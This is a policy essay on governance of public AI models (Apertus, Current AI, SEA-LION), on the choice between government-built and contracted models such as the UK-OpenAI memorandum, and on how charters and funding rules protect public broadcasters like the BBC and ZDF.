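Swisscom plays a much smaller part in Apertus than Nvidia does in OMAI. Most of the support for Apertus is public. CSCS has devoted more than 10 million GPU hours on its Alps supercomputer to Apertus and some specialised models. The ETH Board, which supervises ETH Zurich, EPFL and four federal research institutes, also funds the work. Swisscom describes itself as a strategic partner and doesn't put a figure on its contribution. It is an unusual commercial partner because the Swiss government owns most of its shares.

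Two academics from EPFL and one from ETH Zurich lead the project. Only they, their universities or the ETH Board could change its purpose. Swisscom could try to persuade them, but it doesn't control the computing time they depend on.

The universities publish Apertus under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. They can't withdraw that permission from people who follow the licence's terms. If Swisscom left, the project would lose some money and a Swiss host for business customers, but it would keep the Alps supercomputer, the research staff and the weights. Nvidia would be much harder to replace, because Alps runs on its chips.

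The Apertus team also has to compete with other scientists for computing time. Ibrahim reports that Apertus uses a significant share of the available public computing, and its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledges some debate about that. The Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind Apertus, distributes time to large projects through open calls. The third call allocated 8.5 million GPU hours, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. A team that depends on public compute has to keep justifying its share, much as a university with cloud credits has to ask for more. The advantage of public compute is that the supercomputing centre has no chatbot of its own to protect from competition.

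The model itself changed most with version 1.5, which the team released in July 2026. It can process images and audio as well as text, and it is better at reasoning, following instructions and using other software. The team has also released 16 compact models for people with less computing power, and it plans to release version 2.0 in 2027.

Besides the four million downloads, Lavrovsky knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred models derived from Apertus. These figures measure use better than downloads do, although they count trials as well as services that people rely on. According to CSCS, journalists at Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, run Apertus in their own newsroom to prepare a daily briefing and to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves. Researchers at EPFL have used Apertus as one of the base models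 for MeditronFO, a medical project. None of these uses suggests that the project has drifted towards Swisscom's business.

The quality gap is a bigger problem. In the team's own tests, the original 70-billion-weight model scored well below open-weight models of similar size, particularly in programming, mathematics and reasoning. An engineer at Artificialy, a company in Ticino that builds services on Apertus, told Ibrahim that the first version was around two years behind the best American models when it came out. Artificialy often prefers Apertus for translation, especially between Switzerland's national languages or with sensitive documents. But the company finds even version 1.5 weaker than other open-weight models at tasks with several independent steps, such as comparing and booking flights.

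Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tested Apertus in a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city. Version 1.5 gave more useful answers than its predecessor and was more likely to indicate when it lacked information. But it still lagged behind commercial models on the measure Liip cares about most, whether the available sources support every part of an answer. Some of the errors came from other parts of the search tool, including one about Zurich's population that occurred because the software did not select the most recent source. Liip has not yet used Apertus for a client.

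Part of the gap comes from the team's limits on its training data, since companies can also use licensed or undisclosed material. Some of the rest comes from limited compute. Neither has much to do with Swisscom. The project has kept its commitments on openness and languages so far. Its greater risk is that too few people will find the result good enough to use, which Vincent and colleagues feared for public AI in general.

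### Current AI

Current AI, a nonprofit that began at the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, wants to build a free public alternative to the models of large technology companies. Some of its money comes from companies that sell AI. *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) names France, Google DeepMind and Salesforce as backers and puts the total committed at $400 million, about a sixth of the target of $2.5 billion over five years.

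Current AI is a nonprofit, so it has no shares to sell and can't pay out profits. The companies that fund it therefore can't own part of it, the way Google can own part of Anthropic. This removes one reason for them to steer the organisation, but they can still influence it because they may or may not give again, and Current AI still has to raise most of its budget.

Formal control depends on the board, as at other nonprofits. A company could directly affect the nonprofit's purpose if it appointed a director or if the board needed its consent for large decisions. If it only gave money, its influence would depend on the board wanting to keep it happy. For a project meant to compete with its funders, these rights matter more than the size of the donations.

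So far, Current AI has produced Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot that it built in seven weeks with help from open-source developers. The chatbot runs on Apertus, which EPFL reports Current AI chose after an independent evaluation of open-weight models that considered their origins, openness, governance and range of languages. Google, which supports Current AI, also publishes open-weight models, so its support evidently didn't decide the choice. That is mildly reassuring, but an early prototype doesn't threaten Google, and a funder's patience will only be seriously tested if the product begins to take users from the funder's own.

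The design reflects the stated purpose. Alpha Chat doesn't present itself as a person or encourage people to stay as long as possible. It shows users how much time and energy they have spent and lets them delete all their data with one click. A company that earns money from long conversations would have less reason to build it this way.

If Google DeepMind and Salesforce left, Current AI would lose money for hosting and later products, but it would keep its copy of Apertus. Responsibility for the chatbot is divided. Current AI and its project partners operate it, and EPFL says it manages neither the service nor the users' data. Someone with a complaint about an answer might not know whether the fault lies in the model or in what Current AI built on top of it.

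### SEA-LION

SEA-LION adapts other developers' models to the languages of Southeast Asia. AI Singapore, a national programme, runs it and decides its purpose. The developers of the base models are the most important outside suppliers to a project like this, and they can affect its capabilities without funding it or even speaking to its staff.

AI Singapore has adapted several base models, and it built one version of SEA-LION on Apertus. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that it chose Apertus for its openness. Apertus is one of the few models whose developers disclose exactly what data they used and how they trained it, which researchers sometimes need to know. Teo also said that truly open developers can't use some kinds of data, which affects how well their models perform. A different project might reasonably choose a stronger open-weight model from a company and accept that it can't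 inspect the training data.

The Apertus version of AI Singapore's model is a rare case of a public project whose base model also comes from public institutions. AI Singapore still depends on EPFL and ETH Zurich, which answer to Swiss authorities. If they gave Southeast Asian languages less attention in version 2.0, nobody in Singapore could overrule them, but AI Singapore would still have its copy of the current version and enough information about the data to see what had changed.

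Adapting several base models should also make AI Singapore less vulnerable to losing any one supplier, because it has already moved its language material and tests from one model to another. But it has to repeat the training and checks for each new base model.

### How the four projects compare

| Project | Who can change the purpose | Who holds the weights | What leaves with the partner | What has changed |
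|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMAI | NSF, through its agreement, and Ai2's board | Anyone | Nvidia: about half the budget, new chips and software support | At least ten Ai2 staff went to Microsoft; Ai2 still releases fully open models, mostly small ones |
| Apertus | EPFL, ETH Zurich and the ETH Board | Anyone | Swisscom: some money and a host for businesses | Version 1.5 and at least 70 known deployments; the quality gap remains |
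| Current AI | Its board | Anyone, since it uses Apertus | Google DeepMind and Salesforce: money for hosting and new products | It has released an experimental chatbot |
| SEA-LION (Apertus version) | AI Singapore | AI Singapore has its own copy of the base model | The base model's developers: future versions | One version now has a fully open base |

The column on what would leave with a partner is mostly guesswork, because none of the main partners has left. A project may not discover that one of the partner's engineers had been fixing something every week until the partner goes. The best evidence about a sudden loss comes from Ai2, which lost people rather than a partner.

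OMAI's funding and the first release of Apertus are also both less than a year and a half old. Mandate drift is gradual by definition, so if Nvidia or Swisscom were changing a project's priorities, the effects might not be visible yet. There is also no version of Ai2 without Nvidia to use as a comparison. The researchers who left might have done so anyway, and the promise of a new cluster may have persuaded others to stay.

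All four projects also publish their weights or build on weights that others have published, which makes it easier for the projects to survive a partner's departure and for outsiders to follow what happens. We can learn little from them about arrangements that give companies a larger role, such as South Korea's national programme, in which companies build the models, or governments' agreements with OpenAI.

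## Should a government build a public model or contract with a commercial lab?

A government that wants AI in its schools, courts and tax offices can have public bodies build a model, as Switzerland did, or buy access from a commercial lab such as OpenAI. Buying can be very cheap at first. In September 2026 OpenAI agreed to waive its licence fee for American public bodies, normally $15 per user per month, and to halve what they pay for usage, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*.

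### The case for contracting

Commercial labs have the best models, and even people who want a public alternative accept this. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) compares five ways for a country to get advanced AI, including national labs and research consortia, and rates only buying from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as fully competitive. A commercial model is also ready to use, whereas a public lab has to find chips, data and engineers before it can start training one.

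Engineers may be the hardest of these to find. A paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator proposed that the US government own and run AI systems itself. Glenn Lockwood, who has worked in both government supercomputing and the AI industry, replied in October 2024 with *A critique of the call for public AI*, objecting most strongly to the hope for "more affordable mission-driven staff". Lockwood thinks public bodies will keep losing AI specialists until they offer competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports the best people. Ai2's losses to Microsoft suggest that a clear mission isn't enough by itself.

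Lockwood also criticizes the paper for "obliviousness to partnership", because it treats any role for companies as a flaw. Contractors run American national laboratories such as Oak Ridge, and companies such as IBM and Hewlett Packard Enterprise build supercomputers for them. Much of the software behind commercial AI is open source, so governments can help develop it.

This is a good argument against a state trying to own every layer of the stack, but a weaker argument for buying access to a closed model. A lab that sells access to its model decides what the model refuses and when to retire it, while the company that builds a supercomputer for Oak Ridge doesn't decide what scientists calculate on it. Lockwood's examples are closer to Apertus, a model that a public team trained on a machine from commercial suppliers.

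### The case for building

Canada is spending 2 billion Canadian dollars over five years on computing capacity for AI, and OpenAI has been lobbying for a share. Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, the company offers governments partnerships that often include local data centres. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued against such a partnership in *OpenAI Has Shown It Cannot Be Trusted. Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*, published on Schneier on Security in March 2026. They point out that a data centre in Canada doesn't change who owns the model, whose interests it serves or which country's laws bind the company. OpenAI describes the programme as coordinated with the US government.

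Schneier and Sanders's main example is a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, some of which were about gun violence. Employees wanted to alert the police, but the company overruled them. After the shooting, an OpenAI representative met with the provincial government without mentioning the conversations. Schneier and Sanders want democratic institutions to make the rules for such cases, so that the public can see and change them.

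A company shouldn't settle this in private. But a state that reads its citizens' conversations with a chatbot would create its own dangers, and public ownership doesn't guarantee openness. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* warns that people can't see how AI models store and process their data, whether a government builds the models or buys them.

Canada could easily afford the main training run for a model like Apertus. It would cost around $9 million at the price Tan and colleagues assume, about $1.50 per GPU hour, not counting staff, earlier experiments or hosting. Schneier and Sanders put such a model a year or two behind the major commercial ones but consider it "more than adequate for the vast majority of applications". Their argument depends heavily on this claim, and businesses using Apertus have had mixed results.

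### The UK's memorandum with OpenAI

The UK signed an agreement with OpenAI in July 2025. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology [DSIT], 2025) is only about 500 words long. Each section has a general aim, and most also have a list of things that this "may include".

| Section | What the two sides aim to do | What this "may" include |
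|---|---|---|
| 1. Potential of AI | Support the UK's goal of building "sovereign AI" | No examples |
| 2. Adoption | Identify uses for AI models in government and business | Projects in justice, defence and education; training workshops |
| 3. Infrastructure | Identify ways to carry out the government's infrastructure plans | OpenAI taking part in AI Growth Zones, which are areas for data centres |
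| 4. Technical information | Understand what models can do, and reduce security risks | More information sharing and research with the UK AI Security Institute |

The memorandum's closing statement describes it as voluntary and not legally binding, and leaves future procurement decisions open. Even the firmest promises are mostly to collaborate or to look for opportunities. The memorandum sets no prices, deadlines or targets, so neither side could show that the other had broken a promise. But the UK also gave up very little. It didn't promise to spend money or to use only OpenAI, whereas AI developers made both kinds of promise in the deals that the FTC studied.

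The memorandum also has no clause on government data, and the information exchange in section 4 concerns models and their risks. Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government's OpenAI deal* reports that Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science, innovation and technology committee, called the agreement "very thin on detail". She wanted to know what public data OpenAI could use for training, and asked for an assurance that the data would stay in the UK and under UK data protection laws.

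DSIT replied that the partnership gave OpenAI no access to government datasets. In a written answer in September 2025, Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, added that the partnership did not commit the government to any spending, and that the Information Commissioner can take action against any misuse of personal data (Parallel Parliament, *OpenAI*, 2025). These replies settle what the memorandum allows, but a later contract could still include data, and Onwurah was asking about the whole relationship.

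An informal deal can also give a company a head start. Kirkwood (2025), in *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership*, discusses a similar agreement with Google Cloud. A government source told the Guardian that the agreement didn't go out to public tender because no money was changing hands. Cheap early work can lead to much larger contracts. The American data company Palantir provided services to British public bodies for a nominal £1 during the pandemic, and it has won more than £500 million in public contracts since 2023, writes Onwurah (2026) in *The government's overreliance on firms like Palantir is undermining its vision*. Onwurah's committee now wants the health service to leave its £330 million Palantir contract at the February 2027 break and use an in-house or British-owned replacement, according to Good Law Project's *MPs call for government to kick Palantir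 out of the NHS*.

The OpenAI memorandum has produced little so far. In response to a freedom of information request, the government confirmed that DSIT had "not undertaken any trials" under it, UKTN reported in March (*No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU*, 2026). The government didn't need the memorandum to use OpenAI's models. It was already using one in Consult, a tool that sorts public responses to consultations, according to DSIT's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*.

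In September 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a data centre project with Nvidia and the British company Nscale, and the government made the project's main site an AI Growth Zone. OpenAI shelved the project in April 2026, citing regulation and energy costs, though it says it may go ahead when conditions improve. The Guardian later found that OpenAI had apparently never visited the site (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). According to ifeng's *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026), the Guardian also found that £20 billion of the £30 billion "potential investment" the government promoted was purely hypothetical.

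The memorandum is therefore weak evidence about contracting, since neither side had to deliver anything. But it shows how easily a government can announce a partnership without securing any benefit. Chile's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI has the same weakness. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* that the agreement is non-binding and specifies no investment.

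### What buyers get from "sovereign" AI

Companies also sell governments more substantial packages under the name of sovereignty. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, examines what five American companies offer.

Nvidia hands over the most to the buyer. It sells complete AI data centres, often through a national telephone company, along with open-weight models and the software to adapt them, and the buyer can own and run all of it. But switching to another chipmaker would still be hard, and US export controls can delay deliveries, as they did for Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

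Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell cloud computing with different degrees of customer control. In the simplest packages, the American provider still runs the cloud, but data stays in the country and customers may be able to hold their own encryption keys. In others, a local company runs the cloud using American technology. In France, for example, S3NS uses Google's technology but belongs mostly to the French defence company Thales. The most protected systems have no connection to the provider's global network. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to go to court to fight any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues take this as an admission that American law still applies to them.

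OpenAI gives governments the least access to the model itself. They can get ChatGPT adapted to their language and, in some cases, hosted in their country, but they can't inspect or modify the underlying model. OpenAI argues that few countries could realistically own an advanced model, so most should aim for access to a well-adapted one. Some countries can provide data in exchange for access, as Iceland did in a partnership to preserve its language.

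These packages keep sensitive records in the country and have given some local developers their first access to powerful chips. They might be enough for a government worried about privacy. But local hosting does much less for a government worried about losing access, or about a company changing how the model answers, because the company still controls the model and its updates.

### A joint public company

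Tan and colleagues propose a compromise in which countries such as Canada, Japan, France and South Korea would combine their national projects in a single Public AI Company, much as European governments created Airbus to compete with Boeing. Each country would contribute a public lab or a private company such as France's Mistral. These organisations would share compute, pretrain models together and sell one product, and each would adapt the models to its country's language and run them in local data centres.

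A larger organisation could afford better models and would be harder for a foreign company to buy. Finland's Silo AI had used publicly funded supercomputers before the American chipmaker AMD bought it. Tan and colleagues suggest starting with four labs, and estimate that ten people could build a first product in three months with 100,000 GPU hours, worth about $150,000. Those hours are less than 2% of the computing time used in Apertus's main training run, so they would be enough for a service built on existing models. Tan and colleagues estimate that training a leading model would cost $2 billion.

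Politics is the obvious danger, because governments will want work for their own companies. Disagreements of this kind have already damaged Gaia-X, a European cloud project. Tan and colleagues would therefore avoid permanent national quotas, let managers respond to customers rather than politicians, and plan in advance how to close the company if it fails. These measures would protect it from ministers, but Tan and colleagues give few details of how citizens could correct it if it neglected its mandate. Companies such as Mistral would also be members of the organisation and would have more say over its purpose than an outside supplier has.

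### Running public services on local models

A government can also run an open-weight model on its own machines. In *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) at the University of Lisbon tested this approach by building a rival to the chatbot on Portugal's government website, gov.pt. A large technology company provides the official chatbot, which helps people use more than 2,300 public services.

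The Lisbon system first searches the website for pages related to a question. The model checks whether the question is about public services, then writes an answer using up to three of the pages. The researchers tried several models, including Gervásio, a version of Meta's Llama with extra training in Portuguese. They asked each system 146 short questions and longer versions of them. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 5 by how closely they matched the correct ones. The researchers also asked 61 questions that a public chatbot should decline, such as a request to diagnose depression.

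| System | Short questions | Longer questions | Improper questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with search | 4.14 | 3.97 | 98% |
| Official gov.pt chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 | 100% |
| Gervásio 70B without search | 3.53 | 3.55 | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B without search | 3.29 | 3.45 | 92% |
| Gervásio 8B with search | 2.84 | 2.70 | 97% |

The local system and the official one performed about equally well, with only small differences in their scores. The scoring model, Llama 3.3 70B, is also the base for the larger Gervásio, so it may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own. The local system's most serious errors were fairly harmless. It wrongly rejected 6% of the valid questions as outside its subject, rather than giving false information.

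Whether the system is "affordable" is harder to judge, because Branco and colleagues give no prices for equipment, staff or the commercial service. They ran it on a single machine with ten Nvidia GPUs. When 100 people used the larger model at once, half of them waited 23 seconds or more for 100 tokens, about a short paragraph. With 500 users, half waited at least a minute. A national service would need more machines, or a smaller model that answers quickly but much less accurately.

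The experiment supports local hosting for answering questions from a known set of documents. Search raised Gervásio's score on short questions by 0.61 points, while extra training in Portuguese had added 0.24, so finding the right page mattered more than improving the model. The researchers didn't test multi-step tasks, such as working out what someone with an unusual work history is owed.

A government can host models locally and still contract out some of the work. In December 2026 the UK awarded the British company Doubleword a £2 million contract to provide leading open-weight models on British infrastructure for 18 months, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). A £3.1 million contract with Arondite will let the armed forces switch between suppliers' models without replacing the systems around them. Both companies keep the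 intellectual property they create, but the government becomes less dependent on any one model.

### When does control matter more than performance?

A government that relies on a foreign lab can lose access to its models if the lab's own government restricts them. In July 2026 Onwurah's committee warned that the UK "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports that the committee cited American restrictions on Anthropic's latest models and later limits on access to OpenAI's. Lockwood couldn't imagine a successful company withholding an important product from a government over politics, because the damage to its business would outlast any president. That may be right about companies, but Lockwood was writing about the US government, which doesn't face the risk of foreign restrictions when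 it contracts with American labs.

A government should put control first when an adequate model can do the job and many people would suffer if it stopped working or changed without warning. Explaining benefits, translating confidential documents and sorting consultation responses probably meet this test. Control also matters more when a model helps to decide someone's case in court or at a benefits office, because the person affected may need an expert to examine the exact version used. That is very difficult if a company has already replaced it.

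Performance should come first when a weaker model would fail at the task. A public research institute working on a difficult chemistry problem gains little from a model it can inspect if that model can't do the chemistry. Losing access to a better model would delay the work but harm few people right away. In such cases, a government should usually buy the best model available and make sure it can leave the contract.

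The choice is much harder for cyber defence. A hospital network needs the best model to find its weaknesses before attackers do, and it would need that model most during an international crisis, when a foreign government might cut off access. Disagreements about which model to use are often about how far the local model lags behind and how likely a cut-off is. A government can measure the gap by testing both models on its own systems, much as the Lisbon researchers did with gov.pt. It can't measure the chance of a cut-off this way, but it can prepare for one by running a local model alongside the commercial one, so that staff already know how to use it.

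## How do charters protect public broadcasters from governments?

A public body that depends less on companies usually depends more on the state. Public broadcasters have dealt with this dependence for about a century, because many report on the politicians who control their income. The usual protection is a charter (a founding legal document that sets a public body's purpose, governance and duties) or a law with the same function. The BBC, the UK's national broadcaster, works under a royal charter. Germany relies on treaties between its states and on its constitutional court, and the United States relied until recently on an act of Congress.

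### What the BBC's Charter fixes

The monarch grants a royal charter on the advice of ministers. Parliament debates the draft, but the government writes it. The BBC's current charter took effect in January 2017 and expires on 31 December 2027, according to the UK government's *BBC Charter*.

The charter says the BBC's mission is to serve all audiences with impartial, high-quality and distinctive output that informs, educates and entertains. It also sets out five more detailed public purposes: providing impartial news, supporting learning, making creative programmes, serving every part of the UK, and reflecting the country to the world. The BBC may carry out only the kinds of activity the charter lists, and each of its UK services must promote at least one of the purposes. But the purposes are broad enough to cover both a quiz show and a war report, so they rarely settle arguments about what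 the BBC should do, and the rules on who decides matter more.

Article 3 of the BBC's charter requires the BBC to be independent in carrying out its mission, especially in its editorial decisions and the management of its affairs. The next paragraph makes this subject to the rest of the charter, the Framework Agreement and the law. The article therefore protects the BBC well against ministers who put pressure on editors, but very little against changes that ministers make to those rules.

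The Framework Agreement between the BBC and the culture secretary is more detailed than the charter. It covers matters such as the list of services and the rules for commercial activities. The two sides can amend it while a charter is running, as they did in 2022. The BBC has to consent to the agreement but not to the charter.

A board of 14 people runs the BBC.

| Members | Who appoints them | Who can remove them early |
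|---|---|---|
| Chair | Ministers, after an open competition and a hearing before MPs | Ministers, if the culture secretary considers the chair unable, unfit or unwilling to serve |
| Four members for England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland | Ministers; the three devolved governments must agree to their own nation's member | Ministers, on the same grounds |
| Five other non-executives | The board | Two-thirds of the non-executives |
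| Director-general and three other executives | The board | The board, if the chair proposes it |

UK ministers choose five members of the BBC's board and formally appoint them through an order that the monarch approves. Ministers had planned to choose six, according to a 2016 UK government information sheet, but settled for five after talks with the BBC. No board member may seek or take instructions from a minister or anyone else.

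The director-general is also editor-in-chief and has the final say on editorial matters. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told MPs in July 2026 that ministers have no role in choosing the director-general, although she and the chair had talked while the board was making its latest choice (Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

Ofcom, the communications regulator, supervises the BBC and can take up complaints the BBC has already handled. The BBC's board must obey Ofcom's decisions even when it believes they conflict with its other duties, though it can challenge them in court. This keeps enforcement at some distance from ministers, but a minister appoints Ofcom's chair.

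The BBC must publish its board minutes and the reasons for its important decisions, and the head of the National Audit Office audits its accounts. Parliament receives both the accounts and an annual report. These duties give outsiders good evidence for criticising the BBC without giving them the power to direct it.

### Renewal and money

Ministers keep two powerful means of influence over the BBC, the first of which is charter renewal. Nandy told the committee that the BBC would "cease to exist" if the government let the charter expire. Even if no minister threatens this, a broadcaster that will soon be negotiating its future has a reason to avoid annoying the government. VLV, which represents listeners and viewers, argues in its *Culture Media and Sport Committee BBC Royal Charter Review inquiry response* (2026) that political pressure has made the BBC cautious. That is plausible but hard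 to prove, because there is no record of programmes that nobody dared to commission.

The second is money. Most of the BBC's income comes from the licence fee, currently £180 a year, which households pay to watch live television or BBC iPlayer. The culture secretary sets the fee and is required by the charter to assess what the BBC needs, consider its commercial income and consult the BBC, but no independent body has to check the result.

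*Better protecting BBC financial independence*, a King's College London report completed in December 2015, criticised earlier licence fee settlements as ad hoc and lacking parliamentary oversight. The UK government (2016) then promised a settlement every five years, which it said would strengthen the BBC's independence. This was an improvement, but ministers froze the fee for the first two years of the second settlement. According to the UK government's *Updates to BBC Framework Agreement* (2022), that settlement would last six years without any changes. The regular timetable survived, but it didn't protect the amount. In December 2023 ministers switched to a different inflation figure, and the fee rose by 6.7% the following April instead of about 9%.

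The BBC's income from the licence fee has fallen by more than 30% in real terms over the past decade, according to the UK government's *Britain's Story* (2025). Ministers caused only part of the fall, since only 80% of households now pay the fee, although about 94% of adults use the BBC. Governments have also passed costs to the BBC, including free licences for some people over 75. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, has said the BBC will continue to pay for these.

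### Germany's councils and its constitutional court

Germany's constitution leaves broadcasting to the 16 states, partly because of how the Nazis used national radio. ZDF, one of the main public broadcasters, was established by a treaty between the states. A television council elects its director-general and oversees its programmes. The council's members come from churches, trade unions, employers, sports bodies and other parts of society, as well as politics. A smaller administrative council monitors the budget and must approve senior appointments.

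In 2009, ZDF's director-general proposed keeping Nikolaus Brender as editor-in-chief. Conservative politicians on the administrative council, led by the premier of Hesse, Roland Koch, opposed the proposal, and it fell short of the required majority. Many journalists saw the vote as a party removing an editor it couldn't control. Two states with Social Democratic premiers, Rhineland-Palatinate and later Hamburg, asked the Federal Constitutional Court to review the ZDF treaty.

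The court ruled in March 2014 that the treaty was partly unconstitutional. About 44% of the members of both councils were ministers, legislators, party representatives or others close to the state. The court capped this share at one-third. It also barred ministers from decisively influencing who filled the other seats. The states then reduced the television council from 77 members to 60, of whom 20 are linked to the state.

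One judge, Andreas Paulus, thought this cap too lenient and wanted the councils to be largely free of state representatives. The majority accepted some politicians on the councils as part of a varied society, provided they couldn't dominate. The cap doesn't prevent party alignment, because a trade unionist or business leader can vote with a party without holding any office in it. Members of ZDF's council still organise themselves into two informal groups, one leaning towards each of the traditional main parties.

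Germany also separates the calculation of the broadcasters' needs from the political decision about the household fee. The broadcasters send their spending plans to an expert commission, KEF, and each state names one of its 16 members. KEF checks whether the plans are economical and fit the broadcasters' legal task, but it can't judge the programmes. It then recommends a monthly fee, and the state parliaments vote on it. Under the constitutional court's rulings, the parliaments may depart from the recommendation only for narrow reasons, mainly that households couldn't reasonably afford the fee, and they must give reasons that a court can check.

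This arrangement had a serious test in 2020, when KEF recommended raising the contribution from €17.50 to €18.36. Fifteen states were ready to approve the increase, but Saxony-Anhalt's premier withdrew the bill there because the governing conservatives were likely to vote it down alongside the far-right AfD. That stopped the increase, because every state had to approve it. In summer 2021 the constitutional court ruled that Saxony-Anhalt had violated the broadcasters' freedom, and it imposed the increase itself.

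The court's protection is slow. Brender left ZDF four years before the court ruled on ZDF's councils, and the broadcasters went without the higher contribution for more than six months. When KEF recommended another rise for January 2025, the states again failed to introduce it on time, and the broadcasters went back to court.

### The end of America's Corporation for Public Broadcasting

The Public Broadcasting Act of 1967 created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) as a private nonprofit to pass federal money to local radio and television stations. The act forbade federal officials to direct, supervise or control public broadcasting. Presidents appointed CPB's board with the Senate's consent, and no party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats.

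At first, the law didn't protect the funding of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB). President Nixon, who disliked public television's political coverage, vetoed a funding bill in 1972. In 1975 Congress began funding CPB in advance, and it later settled on approving each year's amount two years ahead, so politicians angry about a programme could do little about the current year's budget.

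This worked fairly well for decades, through several attempts to cut or end the funding. In April 2025 President Trump tried to remove three members of CPB's board, and CPB sued instead of complying. In May Trump ordered CPB to stop funding the two national networks, NPR and PBS, accusing them of bias. CPB replied that it wasn't a federal agency and that the president had no authority over it.

Congress did have that authority, and in July 2025 it cancelled about $1.1 billion that it had already approved for CPB for the next two years. A 1974 budget law allows the Senate to pass such a cancellation by a simple majority, so opponents couldn't filibuster it, and it passed 51 to 48. CPB began closing within weeks, and its board voted to dissolve it in January 2026.

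Advance funding protected the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) from delays and from sudden changes in one year's budget. But it couldn't bind a later Congress, which cancelled two years of promised money in one vote. Stations and networks with other income fared better. NPR received about 1% of its budget directly from federal sources, while some rural stations relied on CPB for at least half of theirs.

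### Article 5 of the European Media Freedom Act

The European Union has tried to turn good practice into binding law. Article 5 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires member states to ensure that public broadcasters are editorially independent. Governments must choose the broadcasters' leaders through open procedures and by criteria set in advance. They may dismiss a leader early only in exceptional cases, and the leader must be able to challenge the dismissal in court. Funding must be adequate, sustainable and predictable. An independent body or mechanism must monitor whether these requirements are met and publish its findings.

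Article 5 of the European Media Freedom Act covers both appointments and money, which makes it more complete than the BBC's charter. But the act doesn't define how much money is adequate, and if a government ignores it, the main remedies are national courts and a case by the European Commission, which can take years. In July 2024, when the act was in force but Article 5 didn't yet apply, Slovakia replaced its public broadcaster, RTVS, with a new organisation and so ended its director's term early. Article 5 has never applied to the BBC, because the UK has left the EU.

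### The BBC's crisis of November 2025

The BBC's charter does not allow ministers to remove its director-general. When Tim Davie left the post in November 2025, he resigned, six days after a newspaper began publishing a leaked memo.

The memo came from Michael Prescott, a former political journalist who had spent three years as an outside adviser to the BBC board's committee on editorial standards. He sent it to the board after leaving that role, and the Daily Telegraph reported on it from 3 November. The most damaging part concerned *Trump: A Second Chance?*, a documentary from October 2024. Its makers had joined two passages from more than 50 minutes apart in Trump's speech of 6 January 2021, so that he seemed to be urging supporters to march to the Capitol and fight. Prescott also criticised the BBC's coverage of Gaza and of transgender issues.

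Davie and the head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned on 9 November. Davie gave the coming charter review as one reason, according to the trade outlet IBC. On 10 November the chair, Samir Shah, apologised for an error of judgement in the edit. Trump later sued for defamation, and the BBC said it would fight the case.

One interpretation is that oversight worked, but late. The edit was misleading, and the BBC did not correct it after the standards committee discussed it in January and May 2025. Prescott told MPs that the memo had no political motive. Nandy, who had also publicly criticised the BBC over other programmes, said the BBC's leaders had been "far too slow" to recognise and deal with such problems.

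Another interpretation is that people hostile to the BBC turned an oversight body into a political weapon. Critics pointed to Robbie Gibb, a member of the standards committee who had been Theresa May's communications director. Boris Johnson's government had put him on the board. Gibb told MPs that talk of a political coup was nonsense. At the July 2026 hearing, Rupa Huq, a Labour MP and former BBC employee, called the memo a "dodgy dossier" of cherry-picked examples. She also objected that a committee of about four people had so much influence over the standards of such a large organisation, and said that James Harding, a former director of BBC News, had called the committee a "star chamber".

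The evidence for the first reading is good, because nobody seriously disputes the edit or the delay. The evidence for an organised plot is much weaker. But the memo could be fair about the documentary and still give politicians a way to pressure the BBC. The committee could discuss a complaint for months without publishing an answer, so a leak was the quickest way to get one. If the BBC had corrected the edit in January, the memo would probably have done much less harm. Having a political appointee on the committee also made it easy for each side to doubt the other's motives, whatever Gibb did.

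Shah has since changed and renamed the standards committee, and Davie's successor, Matt Brittin, has appointed a deputy to help with editorial standards. Nandy thought it was too early to know whether these changes would be enough.

### The review of the BBC's Charter

The government opened its review of the BBC's charter in December 2025 with a green paper, a document that sets out options for consultation. More than 120,000 people and organisations responded. The government ruled out funding the BBC from general taxation. Nandy said this was because of the risk of political interference.

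In evidence to Parliament, the BBC asked the government to remove the charter's end date and to ensure that board members, including the chair, are appointed through a clear and transparent process. According to the trade magazine Screen Daily, it accepted that it has no "innate right to exist" and that Parliament and the public should have a say in any decision to close it. The BBC also said that a fixed end date makes it miss out on the discounts suppliers offer on longer contracts.

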